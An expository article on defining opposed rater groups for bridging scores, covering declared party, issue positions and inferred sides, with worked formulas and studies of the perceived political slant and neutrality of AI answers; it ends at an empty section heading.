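# Defining the Opposed Groups in Bridging Scores: Declared Identity and Sides Inferred from Ratings

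## What a bridging score measures and why it needs opposed sides

A bridging score is computed from people's ratings of a text. It is high when raters on opposed sides approve of the text, not merely when many raters do. The text may be an AI model's answer to a political question, a fact-checking note under a social media post, or a participant's statement in an online consultation. Anyone building such a score must first decide who counts as opposed to whom.

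Two AI answers to a contested question, such as whether to shift police funding to social services, can earn the same average approval for quite different reasons. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, had 7,434 people in the United States rate AI answers on 20 contested issues, including that one. Raters said how far they agreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response" on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted into numbers from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). Averaged over the 20 issues, the default answers of the model Grok scored 0.60 among people on the more conservative side of the issue and 0.61 among people on the more liberal side. Answers that GPT was instructed to write from the liberal side's perspective scored 0.47 and 0.75. If the two sides get equal weight, the means are nearly identical, at 0.605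 for Grok and 0.61 for GPT.

Giving the two sides equal weight is also a generous assumption. If seven raters in ten were liberal, Grok's answers would average 0.61 and the one-sided answers 0.67 on the same figures, and anyone picking by the average would pick the text that conservatives like least. Setting a higher threshold does not help much. Birdwatch, the programme in which Twitter users write and rate notes on misleading posts, at first recommended a note when 84% of its ratings were "helpful", regardless of who the raters were. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Birdwatch* that outside researchers found this rule open to coordinated abuse.

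### From ratings to a score

An item is any rated text. A rating matrix has one row for each rater and one column for each item, and each cell holds that rater's rating of that item, if there is one. Most cells are empty. In its first 45 weeks, Birdwatch collected about 160,000 ratings from 7,544 raters, and contributors wrote 15,368 notes, so roughly one cell in 700 held a rating. In the study of AI answers, each participant rated four of 1,600 responses.

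A side is one of the opposed groups of raters that the score compares. Given the matrix and the sides, the simplest bridging score for an item is the approval it gets from the side that likes it least. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, call this max-min agreement and write it as

$$a_{\min}(s) = \min_{G} a(s, G),$$

where a(s, G) is the share of group G that agrees with statement s. Ranking by this number puts at the top the statement whose worst reception is best.

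The other common formula multiplies the groups' approvals together. It comes from Polis, an open-source web tool in which participants submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on one another's. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, define the score of a comment c as

$$C(c) = \prod_{g} P(g, c), \qquad P(g, c) = \frac{1 + \text{agree votes in } g}{2 + \text{all votes in } g}.$$

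Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator prevents extreme values when a group has few votes. A group with no votes contributes 1/2 to the product, and a group with three agreements out of three votes contributes 4/5 instead of 1.

As an illustration, the table applies the formulas to the averages from the study of AI answers. It treats each row as if it were a single answer, uses mean approval in place of the share of voters, and leaves out the small-sample correction. The "balanced" answer gives one short paragraph to each side.

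| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Plain mean | Lowest approval | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| GPT, liberal perspective | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.47 |

The first two rows differ widely in lowest approval but barely in the product. For two sides with mean approval m and a gap of d between them, the product equals m² − (d/2)², so a gap of 0.28 lowers it by only 0.02. Grok's default answer and GPT's tie at 0.60 on lowest approval, because liberal approval above that level doesn't affect the score. The product ranks GPT's answer higher because it includes the liberals' extra approval. It will suit someone who sees value in pleasing one side more, as long as the other side loses nothing.

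With more than two groups, both formulas give a small group something close to a veto. Suppose 100 voters fall into groups of 45, 45 and 10. Statement A wins 75% of every group, while statement B wins 95% of each large group and 10% of the small one. B has higher overall support, 86.5% against 75%, but its lowest approval is 0.10 against A's 0.75, and its product is 0.09 against 0.42. The Polis formula is meant to work this way. *Group Informed Consensus*, a page from The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, presents the formula as a guard against the tyranny of the majority. A product also shrinks as groups are added, so a statement with 75% support in every group scores 0.56 with two groups and 0.24 with five.

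### The formula is one choice, the sides are another

Neither formula specifies how to sort raters into groups. Suppose 60 of 100 raters approve an item. If they are grouped by party, 30 of 50 might approve in each party, so the lowest group approval is 0.60. If they are grouped by their view of the policy the item discusses, 48 of 50 supporters might approve but only 12 of 50 opponents, so the same votes and formula give a lowest group approval of 0.24.

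Some evidence suggests that the choice of formula often matters less than the choice of sides. Stray and colleagues picked the best-balanced answer on each issue by the difference between the sides' approval, and found similar results when they used a ratio or a lowest-approval criterion instead. They used one dataset and kept the sides fixed. The Computational Democracy Project warns that its score "can vary significantly based on what the chosen opinion groups look like". The page gives no figures for how much, so the warning is a practitioner's judgement rather than a measurement.

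The two choices can still interfere with each other. Konya and colleagues worked with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in 2024 to find statements that all sides could support. They scored each statement by its lowest approval across the groups that participants had declared. Participants could not vote on everything, so a model predicted the missing votes. With many groups (by age, gender, religiosity and so on), one wrong prediction about one subgroup could rule out a statement that bridged the divide that mattered. Konya and colleagues therefore made another list with the Community Notes method, which infers the axis of disagreement from the votes, and kept every statement on either list. They describe the project as a case study, not research, and report no test of which list was better. The project does show why adding more declared groups does not necessarily make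 a lowest-approval rule safer.

Who the sides are is the subject of what follows.

### Ways to define the sides

A builder can sort raters by their answers to a question about themselves, which gives declared sides, or by how they rate, which gives inferred sides.

Party is the most obvious thing to ask people about, followed by ideology and demographic traits. Wojcik and colleagues list an early example, a "bi-partisanship leaderboard" for Twitter, among the forerunners of their own method. A research group identified users who described themselves as Democrats or Republicans, then listed the accounts whose tweets drew likes from both groups. These sides exist before anyone rates anything and stay the same whatever the tweet is about.

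Raters can also be sorted more narrowly, by their position on the issue at hand. This places them on a side for that issue only, so two people may be opponents on school vouchers and allies on the death penalty. The Australian policy forum YourView took a similar approach before the 2013 federal election. Participants voted on a proposal and on one another's comments, and each had a credibility rating that depended mainly on winning support from people who disagreed with them about that issue. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) add in *Bridging Systems* that the definition was deliberately circular, in that support counted for more when it came from opponents who were themselves credible, much as a web page ranks higher in a search engine when highly ranked pages link to it. Konya and colleagues date the forum's system to 2012 and regard it as the first implementation of bridging-based ranking. The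 study of AI answers also sorts raters by issue position, using one standard survey question for each of its 20 issues.

Polis, whose development also began in 2012, infers groups from votes instead of asking participants to label themselves. Its software places participants on a two-dimensional map so that people who vote alike sit close together, then divides the map into two to five clusters, which Small and colleagues call opinion groups. These groups are specific to one conversation, and the same people may be grouped differently in another.

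Birdwatch, which Twitter piloted from January 2021 and later renamed Community Notes, also does without groups. Its model places each rater and each note on a continuous scale of viewpoints, and scores a note by the approval that remains after accounting for rater leniency and the match between the rater's and note's viewpoints. Wojcik and colleagues consider it an advantage that the method avoids the extra assumptions of clustering. Lowest-approval and product formulas can't be applied without groups, so the model produces the sides and the score in the same calculation.

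| Basis for the sides | What the builder needs | Early example |
|---|---|---|
| Party, ideology or demographics | One set of answers per rater | Leaderboard of accounts liked by Democrats and Republicans |
| Issue position | One answer per rater and issue | YourView |
| Clusters of raters | Enough votes per rater to place them | Polis |
| Continuous inferred axis | Enough ratings per rater and item to fit a model | Birdwatch |

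### Where the word "bridging" comes from

Writers on social capital had long used "bridging" for ties between people who differ, as opposed to "bonding" ties between people who are alike. Aviv Ovadya brought the word to ranking algorithms in a February 2022 Belfer Center blog post, *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good For Democracy?* (2022), which he expanded into a report that May. He criticised engagement-based ranking, in which a platform promotes whatever people are likely to click on, share or argue about. *Bridging-Based Ranking* (Ovadya, 2022) gives the example of two articles about immigration, one likely to deepen the division between opposing camps and the other likely to help them understand each other. Engagement-based ranking takes no account of that difference and will often favour the divisive article, while bridging-based ranking would favour the one that helps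 the camps understand each other.

The report says little about how a platform would identify the camps. A footnote states that the system must have "some model of societal divides" but doesn't elaborate. Clyde (2022), an early critic, had already raised the point in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, describing the February version as a plan to favour content that reduces "algorithmically inferred societal divisions".

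A year later, Ovadya and Thorburn defined bridging more carefully, as an increase in mutual understanding and trust across divides. A rating matrix doesn't record that, but it can show what they call diverse approval, meaning approval from people who would normally disagree. They present diverse approval as a heuristic with limited evidence behind it. Every score described above measures diverse approval, so a high value means that both sides liked the item. It does not show whether they understand each other any better afterwards. Ovadya and Thorburn note that cat memes might do very well on diverse approval without bridging anything important.

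They also list as an open problem how to tell the divides that matter from harmless ones, such as the divide between librarians and people who like fishing. This is mostly a problem for inferred sides, because rating data may contain many patterns of agreement and disagreement, and a method that finds the strongest one cannot determine whether it is political. Declared sides avoid the problem only because a person has already chosen the divide, and that person can be wrong about which divide explains the disagreement.

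### Why the question arises for AI

Researchers now use ratings from opposed sides to judge whether an AI model is politically neutral. In July 2025 the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors, and AI companies have been tuning their models against their own neutrality tests. According to Stray and colleagues, those tests measure only slant along the American liberal-conservative line and are not checked against human ratings. Stray and colleagues instead define neutrality by approval alone. An answer is neutral if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's, and if its approval from the two sides is the closest to equal. What counts as neutral therefore depends on which sides are compared. GPT's default answers, with approval of 0.60 and 0.72 from the two sides, lean liberal when the sides are people who disagree on the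 issues, but the same answers could show no lean between other groups, such as men and women.

Bridging scores also help to decide which AI-written text people see. In the peacebuilding project, a language model condensed the high-scoring statements into joint declarations, and participants then voted on them. Konya and colleagues first developed this combination of methods to draft policy in OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme. Ovadya and Thorburn point out that developers can also build a bridging signal into the reward used to train a machine learning model. Training then pushes the model towards text that both chosen sides approve of, but it doesn't push the model to bridge a divide that the designers left out of the score.

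## Sides defined by declared party, ideology or demographics

The most direct way to find out which side raters belong to is to ask them. This method is easy to explain, but the builder must make several decisions before any ratings come in.

### From a question to a score

Surveys in the United States usually ask about party identification, often in two steps. People first say whether they think of themselves as a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. Partisans then say how strong their attachment is, and independents say whether they lean towards either party. The answers form a seven-point scale from strong Democrat (1) to strong Republican (7), with 4 for independents who lean neither way.

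Other wordings of the question divide people differently. A question about the last presidential vote leaves non-voters without a side, and a question about party registration doesn't work in states without it. A question about ideology puts a conservative Democrat on the same side as most Republicans.

The builder then has to decide what to do with people who name neither party. Bhadani, Yamaya and colleagues (2022), in *Political audience diversity and news reliability in algorithmic ranking*, used a panel of 6,890 American internet users, of whom 37.8% identified as Democrats and 26.3% as Republicans. Keeping only those two groups would discard 36% of the panel. Counting leaners as partisans, as Bhadani and colleagues do when they compare the parties, recovers some of these people, but the sides then include people who don't call themselves Democrats or Republicans. Independents can also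 form a third side. If their true approval of an item lies between that of the two parties, adding them doesn't change the lowest approval, but the builder has to pay for another group of raters.

A sample that mirrors the population may be a poor one for a bridging score. *A Political Spectrograph* (2025), a study of American ideology, recruited 508 people to match the country on age, gender, race or ethnicity, and party identification. If 30% of such a sample were Republicans, the Republican average would rest on about 150 people. Since a bridging score gives each side equal influence, it makes more sense to recruit equal numbers from each side and use weights only within a side, for instance to keep graduates from dominating the Republican average.

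Weights cost precision. If rater i has weight wᵢ, the weighted sample carries about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

equally weighted raters. Suppose 60% of Republicans have no degree but only 20 of the 100 Republican raters are in that position. Correcting this takes a weight of 3 for those 20 and 0.5 for the other 80, which leaves an effective sample of 50.

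The builder can now compute each side's approval and its uncertainty. For a share p among n raters, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The table shows what happens as the builder divides 400 people who rated one item into smaller and smaller groups. Crossing two parties with two genders and two age bands gives eight groups. In this example, 60% of every group would approve of the item if everyone in the group rated it, so the groups don't actually disagree.

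| Groups | Raters per group | Margin of error for each group | Lowest group approval, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | ±4.8 points | 0.60 |
| 2 | 200 | ±6.8 points | 0.58 |
| 4 | 100 | ±9.6 points | 0.55 |
| 8 | 50 | ±13.6 points | 0.50 |
| 16 | 25 | ±19.2 points | 0.43 |

The margin doubles when the number of groups rises from two to eight. The last column (calculated with a normal approximation) shows a bigger problem for a lowest-approval score, because some group will nearly always come out low by chance, and the score uses only that group's approval. With 16 groups, an item that all groups like equally scores 0.43 instead of 0.60. The same bias makes an item with few raters look worse than an equally good item with many.

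These are raters per item, not raters in the whole study. In the study by Stray and colleagues, each answer averaged about 19 ratings, which is far too few to score a single answer by side with any confidence. Averages over many answers from the same model are much steadier. The margin must also allow for repeated ratings by one person, since 18 ratings from one rater carry less information than one rating from each of 18 raters.

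Finally, the builder puts the approvals into the lowest-approval or product formula. Publishing each side's approval and margin of error next to the result helps readers, because they can't tell from the score alone how uncertain it is. For example, a lowest approval of 0.50 from 50 raters is compatible with a true value of 0.60.

### Party and the perceived slant of AI answers

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford used declared party to study how Americans perceive political slant in AI answers. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that they asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions, on topics including school vouchers, birthright citizenship and the death penalty. Respondents compared answers head to head and judged their slant. *Model Slant dashboard shows how American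 partisans view LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people, or about 18 each.

Republicans and Democrats mostly agreed on the direction of the slant. On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven, but Republicans thought the slant was stronger.

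Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* reports a later run on the major models released by late summer 2025. Republicans again saw more left slant than Democrats or independents did, but even Democrats saw it in three of the five models.

These are judgements of slant, so they can't be used directly in a bridging score, which needs ratings of approval. The researchers also scored each model by averaging all its evaluations, so the scores depend on the party mix of the sample. Since Republicans see more slant, adding Republicans would make every model look further left.

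Respondents in the same research also rated the quality of the answers, which is closer to approval, and Hall's essay breaks these ratings down by party. Republicans rated Republican-slanted answers higher than Democrats and independents did, and Democrats rated Democratic-slanted answers higher than the other two groups did. But all three groups rated unslanted answers much higher than slanted ones. Party therefore predicted how highly respondents rated a slanted answer, but not which type of answer they rated highest. A party-based bridging score and a plain average would probably both favour the unslanted answers. These results need some caution, because people may call an answer slanted partly because they think it is bad.

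Polarization Research Lab found that an instruction to be neutral reduced the text's perceived left slant, particularly among Republicans, who had initially seen the most slant. A builder who looks only at the pooled average would miss this difference between the parties.

Surveys of this size are expensive, but language models may not be accurate enough to replace partisan raters. Hall told Harrison in May 2025 that AI could not yet predict users' perceptions accurately, and his later essay reports that models' ratings of slant often differ from those of real Americans. Newer models may do better, but a builder who wants to use simulated Republicans to make up for a shortage of Republican raters would still have to compare their ratings with those of real Republicans first.

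### Three sides among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

The American studies assume two main sides. Konya and colleagues chose three for the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, although it also seemed to have two obvious sides. They reasoned that Palestinian citizens of Israel might not fully identify with either Israelis or Palestinians, and that a two-way division could marginalise them. The final dialogue therefore compared Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza.

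The way a builder divides people into sides can change a statement's score considerably. In a made-up example, 38 of 40 Israeli Jews, 5 of 10 Palestinian citizens of Israel, and 90% of Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza agree with a statement. If each group counts as its own side, the statement's lowest approval is 0.50. If the builder counts all citizens of Israel as one side, 43 of 50 agree and the lowest approval is 0.86, so disagreement among Palestinian citizens of Israel has little effect on the ranking.

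The three groups first held separate dialogues, with around 100 participants in all, and about 120 people then took part in the joint one. The organisers expected unequal turnout but did not want to turn anyone away, so they used measures that give each side the same influence whatever its size. One was lowest agreement. For another, they asked participants to rank the statements, computed a score from the rankings within each side, and averaged the three scores. If 80, 30 and 10 people had come from the three sides, one person in the smallest would have counted as much as eight in the largest. This is fair between sides, but it makes the result depend heavily on which ten people came from the smallest side.

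In the last step, every participant voted on every final statement, so the results included no predicted votes. Five demands to world leaders each won at least 90% agreement on every side. Five messages to residents of the region each won at least 84%, with the lowest figure for a call to end the occupation and settlement expansion.

These percentages are high, but the groups were small. If the 120 participants had divided evenly, each side would have had 40 people, and the margin of error on 84% would be about 11 points. A bigger limitation is that all the participants were self-selected peacebuilders, and Konya and colleagues warn against reading the results as the views of Israelis and Palestinians in general. The project shows that a builder can find statements with broad support across three declared sides, but it didn't test whether using two sides would have produced different statements.

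The organisers chose the demographic questions by considering which divisions were likely to matter, what they needed to know to judge how representative the group was, and whether the answers could identify someone. The risk of identification is another limit on how finely a group can be divided, since a few traits may be enough to single out one person among 120. The organisers also withheld the separate results for each side because they feared malicious use, so readers can see that the lowest agreement with the statement on occupation was 84%, but not which side it came from.

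### Party as a scale: the audiences of news sites

Declared party doesn't have to produce separate sides. Bhadani and colleagues kept the full seven-point scale and asked how varied a website's audience was. Their main measure was the variance of the visitors' positions,

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i-\bar{s})^2,$$

where sᵢ is visitor i's place on the scale and s̄ is the audience's average. An audience made up half of strong Democrats and half of strong Republicans has a variance of 9. If the halves sit at points 3 and 5 instead, the variance is 1. An audience of pure independents scores 0, as does one of only strong Democrats.

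The panel members had agreed to let researchers record their web traffic in seven periods between October 2016 and March 2019. Bhadani and colleagues compared each site's audience with the site's reliability score from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites from 0 to 100. Audience size was almost unrelated to reliability, with a correlation of 0.03, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Audience diversity had a correlation of 0.38 with reliability, after adjusting for the audience's average partisanship.

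That figure counts each visitor once, however much they read. When the researchers weighted visitors by the number of pages they viewed, the correlation fell to 0.22. A site may attract a few visitors from the other party while a loyal audience does most of the reading. The same could happen with ratings if a few very active raters supply most of one side's votes.

The relation between audience diversity and reliability was also much stronger for sites whose average visitor was a Republican than for sites whose average visitor was a Democrat. Audience diversity was therefore a less useful signal of reliability for the Democratic-leaning sites, even though the formula treats both parties alike.

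The researchers then built diversity into a standard recommendation algorithm, which predicts a user's interest in a site from the browsing of similar users. They gave each site a bonus that rose with the variance of its audience. The algorithm then recommended more reliable sites, and its predictions of what users would visit were only slightly less accurate.

Declared party may not match what people actually read, since a self-described Democrat might visit mostly conservative sites. Bhadani and colleagues therefore also grouped users by the slant of the sites they visited, using an outside measure of which sites liberals and conservatives shared on Facebook. The new algorithm especially helped readers of conservative sites and people with the most one-sided reading, and it also helped self-declared Republicans. These results are reassuring about who benefits, but they are weaker evidence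 about the party labels themselves, because every comparison still used declared partisanship to calculate the bonus. The bonus is also based on visits, and people visit sites they dislike, so it is best seen as related to a bridging score rather than an example of one.

### How well a party label predicts opinions

A party label is useful for a bridging score only if people who share it tend to react alike. In *Detect opinion-based groups and reveal polarisation in survey data*, Dinkelberg, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2021) looked for groups using only answers to policy questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running series of surveys. They then checked which party the members of each group had declared.

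They put every answer on a scale from −1 to 1 and gave each pair of respondents a similarity score, equal to the number of questions minus the sum of the differences between their answers. With ten questions, two people who answered identically scored 10. The researchers linked the most similar pairs into a network. An algorithm then repeatedly removed the link that lay on the largest number of shortest paths between people, until the network split into groups.

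| Opinion group | Democrats | Republicans | Independent or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, mostly Democratic | 612 | 119 | 372 |
| 2016, mostly Republican | 151 | 596 | 424 |
| 2012, larger group | 1,004 | 547 | 942 |
| 2012, smaller group | 71 | 308 | 167 |

In 2016, 20% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans were in the group where the other party had the majority. Independents and people of unknown party split almost evenly between the two groups. At least for these questions, independents look more like a mixture of the other two sides than a centre bloc, which is a reason not to treat them as a separate side.

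Party labels appear to match the groups far less well in 2012, when 64% of Republicans were in the same group as most Democrats. The method may explain part of this. MacCarron, Maher and Quayle (2020), in *Identifying opinion-based groups from survey data*, used eight policy questions and had similar trouble separating the parties in 2012. But when they reduced each answer to positive or negative, the 2012 respondents divided into two groups of similar size, one mostly Republican and the other mostly Democratic. The 2016 figures are a better guide, although Dinkelberg and colleagues had selected the questions for their ability to distinguish Democrats from Republicans. Questions chosen without regard to party would probably show a weaker match between party and group.

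A label that fits the opinion groups imperfectly makes divisive items look more bridging than they are. Suppose an item wins 80% approval in the mostly Democratic opinion group and 30% in the mostly Republican one, and that party makes no difference within each group. With the 2016 proportions, which misplace a fifth of the raters, 70% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans would approve. The gap shrinks from 50 points to 32, and the lowest approval rises from 30% to 38%.

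Survey opinions are not ratings of AI answers, so a builder should measure the fit on the ratings at hand. A simple check is the share of the variation in ratings that the label accounts for. With two equally large sides whose averages differ by d, and a standard deviation of s within each side, that share is

$$\frac{(d/2)^2}{(d/2)^2+s^2}.$$

With s at 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, a gap of 0.12 between the sides accounts for only 4% of the variation. The gap of 0.28 that Stray and colleagues found for answers written from the liberal perspective (with sides based on issue position) would account for 18%. So most of the variation can lie within the sides even when an answer is plainly one-sided. The same check works for age, gender or education, and is worth running before the builder adds any of them to the score, because a trait that accounts for almost none of the variation still divides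 the sample and widens the margins.

A low share could mean that raters are also divided in a way the label doesn't capture, which a party-based score cannot reveal. But it doesn't prove that the sides are wrong, because raters may simply differ in taste or in how generously they use the scale, and those differences don't need bridging.

### Arguments for and against declared sides

The best argument for declared sides is that people say which side they are on. A rater who calls herself a Republican knows which side her vote will count towards. An outsider can object that a group is missing, or dispute a choice such as treating Palestinian citizens of Israel as a separate side. Konya and colleagues also had representatives of each side review the questions and results together, which would have been difficult if an algorithm had produced the sides.

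Declared sides also have practical advantages. A new rater has a side without needing a voting history. The groups stay the same from item to item, so a builder can compare scores across topics. Declared party can serve as an outside check on inferred sides, as in the survey by party that accompanied Birdwatch.

Declared labels are coarse. Democrats disagree with one another about policing or trade, and a statement that pleases the majority in both parties may have strong opponents in each. The two-party frame also works poorly outside two-party systems. In a country with six parties, someone has to decide which ones count as opposed, and that decision may be more contentious than anything the raters judge. People can also misreport their party.

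Categories fixed in advance can also go out of date. Dinkelberg and colleagues had to remove considerably more links to separate the opinion groups in 2012 than in 2016, which they take as a sign that Americans had become more polarised along party lines. A bridging score based on declared party would have used the same two labels in both years, even though their relation to people's opinions had changed.

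For broad American political questions, party with leaners included is a reasonable default. It is easy to ask about, everyone understands it, and in the 2016 data it matched the opinion groups for about four partisans in five. The case for using party is much weaker for a single contested policy, because the builder could add one question asking where each rater stands on that policy instead of guessing from party.

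## Sides defined by a person's position on the issue

People in the same party can be almost evenly divided on an issue. In July 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 84% of Republicans and Republican leaners favoured the death penalty, while Democrats and Democratic leaners split 51% to 48%. A score that defines its sides by party therefore puts supporters and opponents of the death penalty together in the Democratic group.

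If 80% of supporters and 30% of opponents approved of an AI answer, then on Pew's figures its lowest approval would be 56% when raters are grouped by party and 30% when they are grouped by position. Asking each rater one extra question is enough to reveal the difference.

### One question for each issue

Stray and colleagues built their study of AI answers, released as the dataset PARETO, on such questions. Each issue has a survey question, which they call its "canonical question", with two opposing positions as answers. For each of four randomly selected issues, participants stated their own position, read a user's question and an AI answer to it, and said how far they agreed with seven statements. Five were about whether the answer summarised the issue well, was fair, included the rater's view, was biased against that view, and had the rater's approval. The other two were about trusting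 the AI and using it again. Participants didn't know which model had written the answer.

The 7,434 participants gave 29,736 issue positions and 208,152 ratings. The users' questions came almost entirely from Reddit. The researchers chose ten questions per issue, two at each of five levels from strongly for the policy to strongly against it, for a total of 200 prompts.

Each prompt had eight answers, for a total of 1,600. Five were the default answers of five models, and GPT wrote the other three: one for the policy, one against it, and one balanced. GPT wrote the balanced answer by condensing the two one-sided answers into paragraphs of equal length, between a short opening and a short close. The "for" paragraph came first for half the prompts.

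The researchers recruited a sample of 45% conservatives, 15% moderates and 40% liberals through Prolific, an online panel that already had these labels on file. They used the labels only to get enough people on each side, and had to raise the payment from $2.25 to $3.00 to find enough conservatives. The participants were mostly women and relatively young, so the results may not hold for the whole country.

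### Maximum equal approval

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposed asking people on each side whether an answer fairly represents their view, among others. The best answer would be the one with the highest approval that both sides reach equally, which he called maximum equal approval. Since two sides rarely approve of a real answer at exactly the same rate, the 2026 study defines maximum equal approval in two steps.

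Let Y(x) be the possible answers to prompt x, and let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the two sides' approval of answer y. An answer y is on the Pareto frontier P(x) if no other answer y′ in Y(x) satisfies

$$s_1(x,y') \ge s_1(x,y) \quad\text{and}\quad s_2(x,y') \ge s_2(x,y),$$

with at least one of the inequalities strict. The answer of maximum equal approval is then

$$y_x^* = \arg\min_{y \in P(x)} \left| s_1(x,y) - s_2(x,y) \right|.$$

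The builder discards any answer if another has higher approval from one side and at least equal approval from the other, then picks the remaining answer whose approval is most even across the two sides. Without the first step, an answer that both sides disliked equally could win.

The rule can be strict about equality. Suppose one answer has approval of 0.50 from both sides and another has 0.49 and 0.80. Neither has higher approval from both sides, so both are on the frontier, and the rule selects the first. The second would raise one side's approval by 30 points and lower the other's by one, and the product formula would select it. Stray and colleagues expect that small changes of wording could produce answers in between, which would make such a choice unnecessary, but a builder with only eight answers may still face it. The selected answer is also only the best of those tested, and a ninth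 could score higher.

### What the ratings showed

The table gives average approval over the 20 issues and the number of issues on which each answer reached the frontier or won. "Conservative side" means the people who took the more conservative position on a given issue.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues on the frontier | Issues won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 13 | 2 |
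| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15 | 3 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT, conservative perspective | 0.74 | 0.48 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT, liberal perspective | 0.47 | 0.75 | 14 | 0 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 17 | 12 |

The balanced answer won on 60% of the issues. Four of the five default answers had more approval from the liberal side, and GPT's had the widest gap, at 12 points. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The best answers on school vouchers and on legal protection for hate speech reached 0.70 with both, while the best answers on abortion and healthcare scored lower.

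Grok's near-equal averages are misleading because its leans on individual issues cancelled out. Its answers got higher approval from the liberal side on abortion and affirmative action, and from the conservative side on deportation and taxing the wealthy. Averaging the lower of the two sides' approvals on each issue gives Grok 0.56, compared with 0.67 for the balanced answer.

Each side approved most of answers written from its own perspective. Its approval of the balanced answer was less than 10% lower on average, but 26% lower among conservatives on abortion and 14% lower among liberals on police funding. The balanced answers gave both sides equal space, so the researchers attribute the lower approval to people who objected to any inclusion of the other side. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

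Agreement that the answer "is fair" dropped much less than approval did, by no more than 2% on average. Some people evidently accept an answer as fair but don't approve of it, so a builder who asks about fairness, which is closer to Stray's original proposal, will see a smaller drop in ratings from balancing answers than one who asks about approval.

The balanced answer had an advantage because GPT wrote it from the same two positions that defined the sides. Its success shows that people will approve of an answer that gives their opponents equal space, but the same answer might not do as well with two groups divided in some other way.

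The count of issues won is also less certain than the averages. Each type of answer had about 186 ratings per issue, or 93 per side if the sides were equal in size. With a standard deviation of 0.30, the margin of error is about 0.06 for each side's approval and 0.09 for the gap between them, so a close result on a single issue could easily be due to chance. For averages over all 20 issues, the margin for each side falls to about 0.01.

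The defaults came from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick, all with reasoning switched off. These models were available in early 2026, and their developers have since released successors, so the leans in the table may not hold for current models. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Business Today, 2026) describes a later Washington Post test that classified the arguments in chatbot answers instead of measuring approval. That test also found ChatGPT mostly left-leaning.

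### How far issue positions depart from ideology

Stray and colleagues object that a single liberal-conservative axis is adequate only if every controversy divides people the same way. To test whether it does, they applied principal component analysis to participants' issue positions. The method finds the direction along which people's answers vary most, then the direction that captures the most remaining variation, and so on.

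The first component ran from liberal to conservative. The second captured almost as much variation, and positions on labour unions and the death penalty aligned more closely with it than with the first. The researchers describe these two issues as nearly independent of the liberal-conservative axis.

National polls suggest a much stronger connection with party. According to Gallup (2026), 89% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans approve of unions. The Death Penalty Information Center reports an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 82% of Republicans but only 32% of Democrats favoured the death penalty. If the two parties are equally large, the correlation between party and position is moderate on both issues, at about 0.4 for unions and, for the death penalty, about 0.5 on Gallup's figures or 0.35 on Pew's.

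The study's design may explain part of the difference. Each participant answered only four of the 20 questions, so about 3% of participants answered both questions in any given pair. If the analysis gives every missing answer a neutral value, a true correlation of 0.30 between two evenly divided issues shrinks to about 0.05. If all the true correlations were 0.30, the first component would have nearly ten times the variance of the second with complete answers, but only twice as much with four answers per person. A strong second component is therefore weak evidence that Americans have a second major axis of disagreement.

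Most participants also gave a mixture of liberal and conservative answers. This is not necessarily a serious problem for a single axis, because a little inconsistency is enough to produce such a mixture. If people took their own camp's position four times in five, independently on each issue, 59% would give a mixed set of four answers.

Self-described ideology also matches the positions imperfectly. In the researchers' plot, some self-described liberals appear among the conservatives and vice versa, and moderates are spread across the whole range. The researchers compared ideology with participants' positions on the issues, but they used only those positions to analyze approval of the answers, so the published results don't show whether ideology would have predicted approval better or worse.

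Age, sex, ethnicity, student status and employment had small effects on approval, almost all indistinguishable from zero. That is a reason not to start with demographic sides for items like these. But the analysis estimated only one overall effect for each trait, so it would miss a case in which men preferred one answer and women another.

The case for defining sides by position on the issue doesn't depend on the component analysis. In Pew's poll, party and position were clearly related, yet half of Democrats were on the same side as most Republicans. The relation can also change quickly. Gallup put Republican approval of unions at 41% in August 2025 and 11 points higher a year later, while Democratic approval barely moved. A builder who asks raters directly for their position doesn't have to track such changes.

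### Why the results still refer to liberals and conservatives

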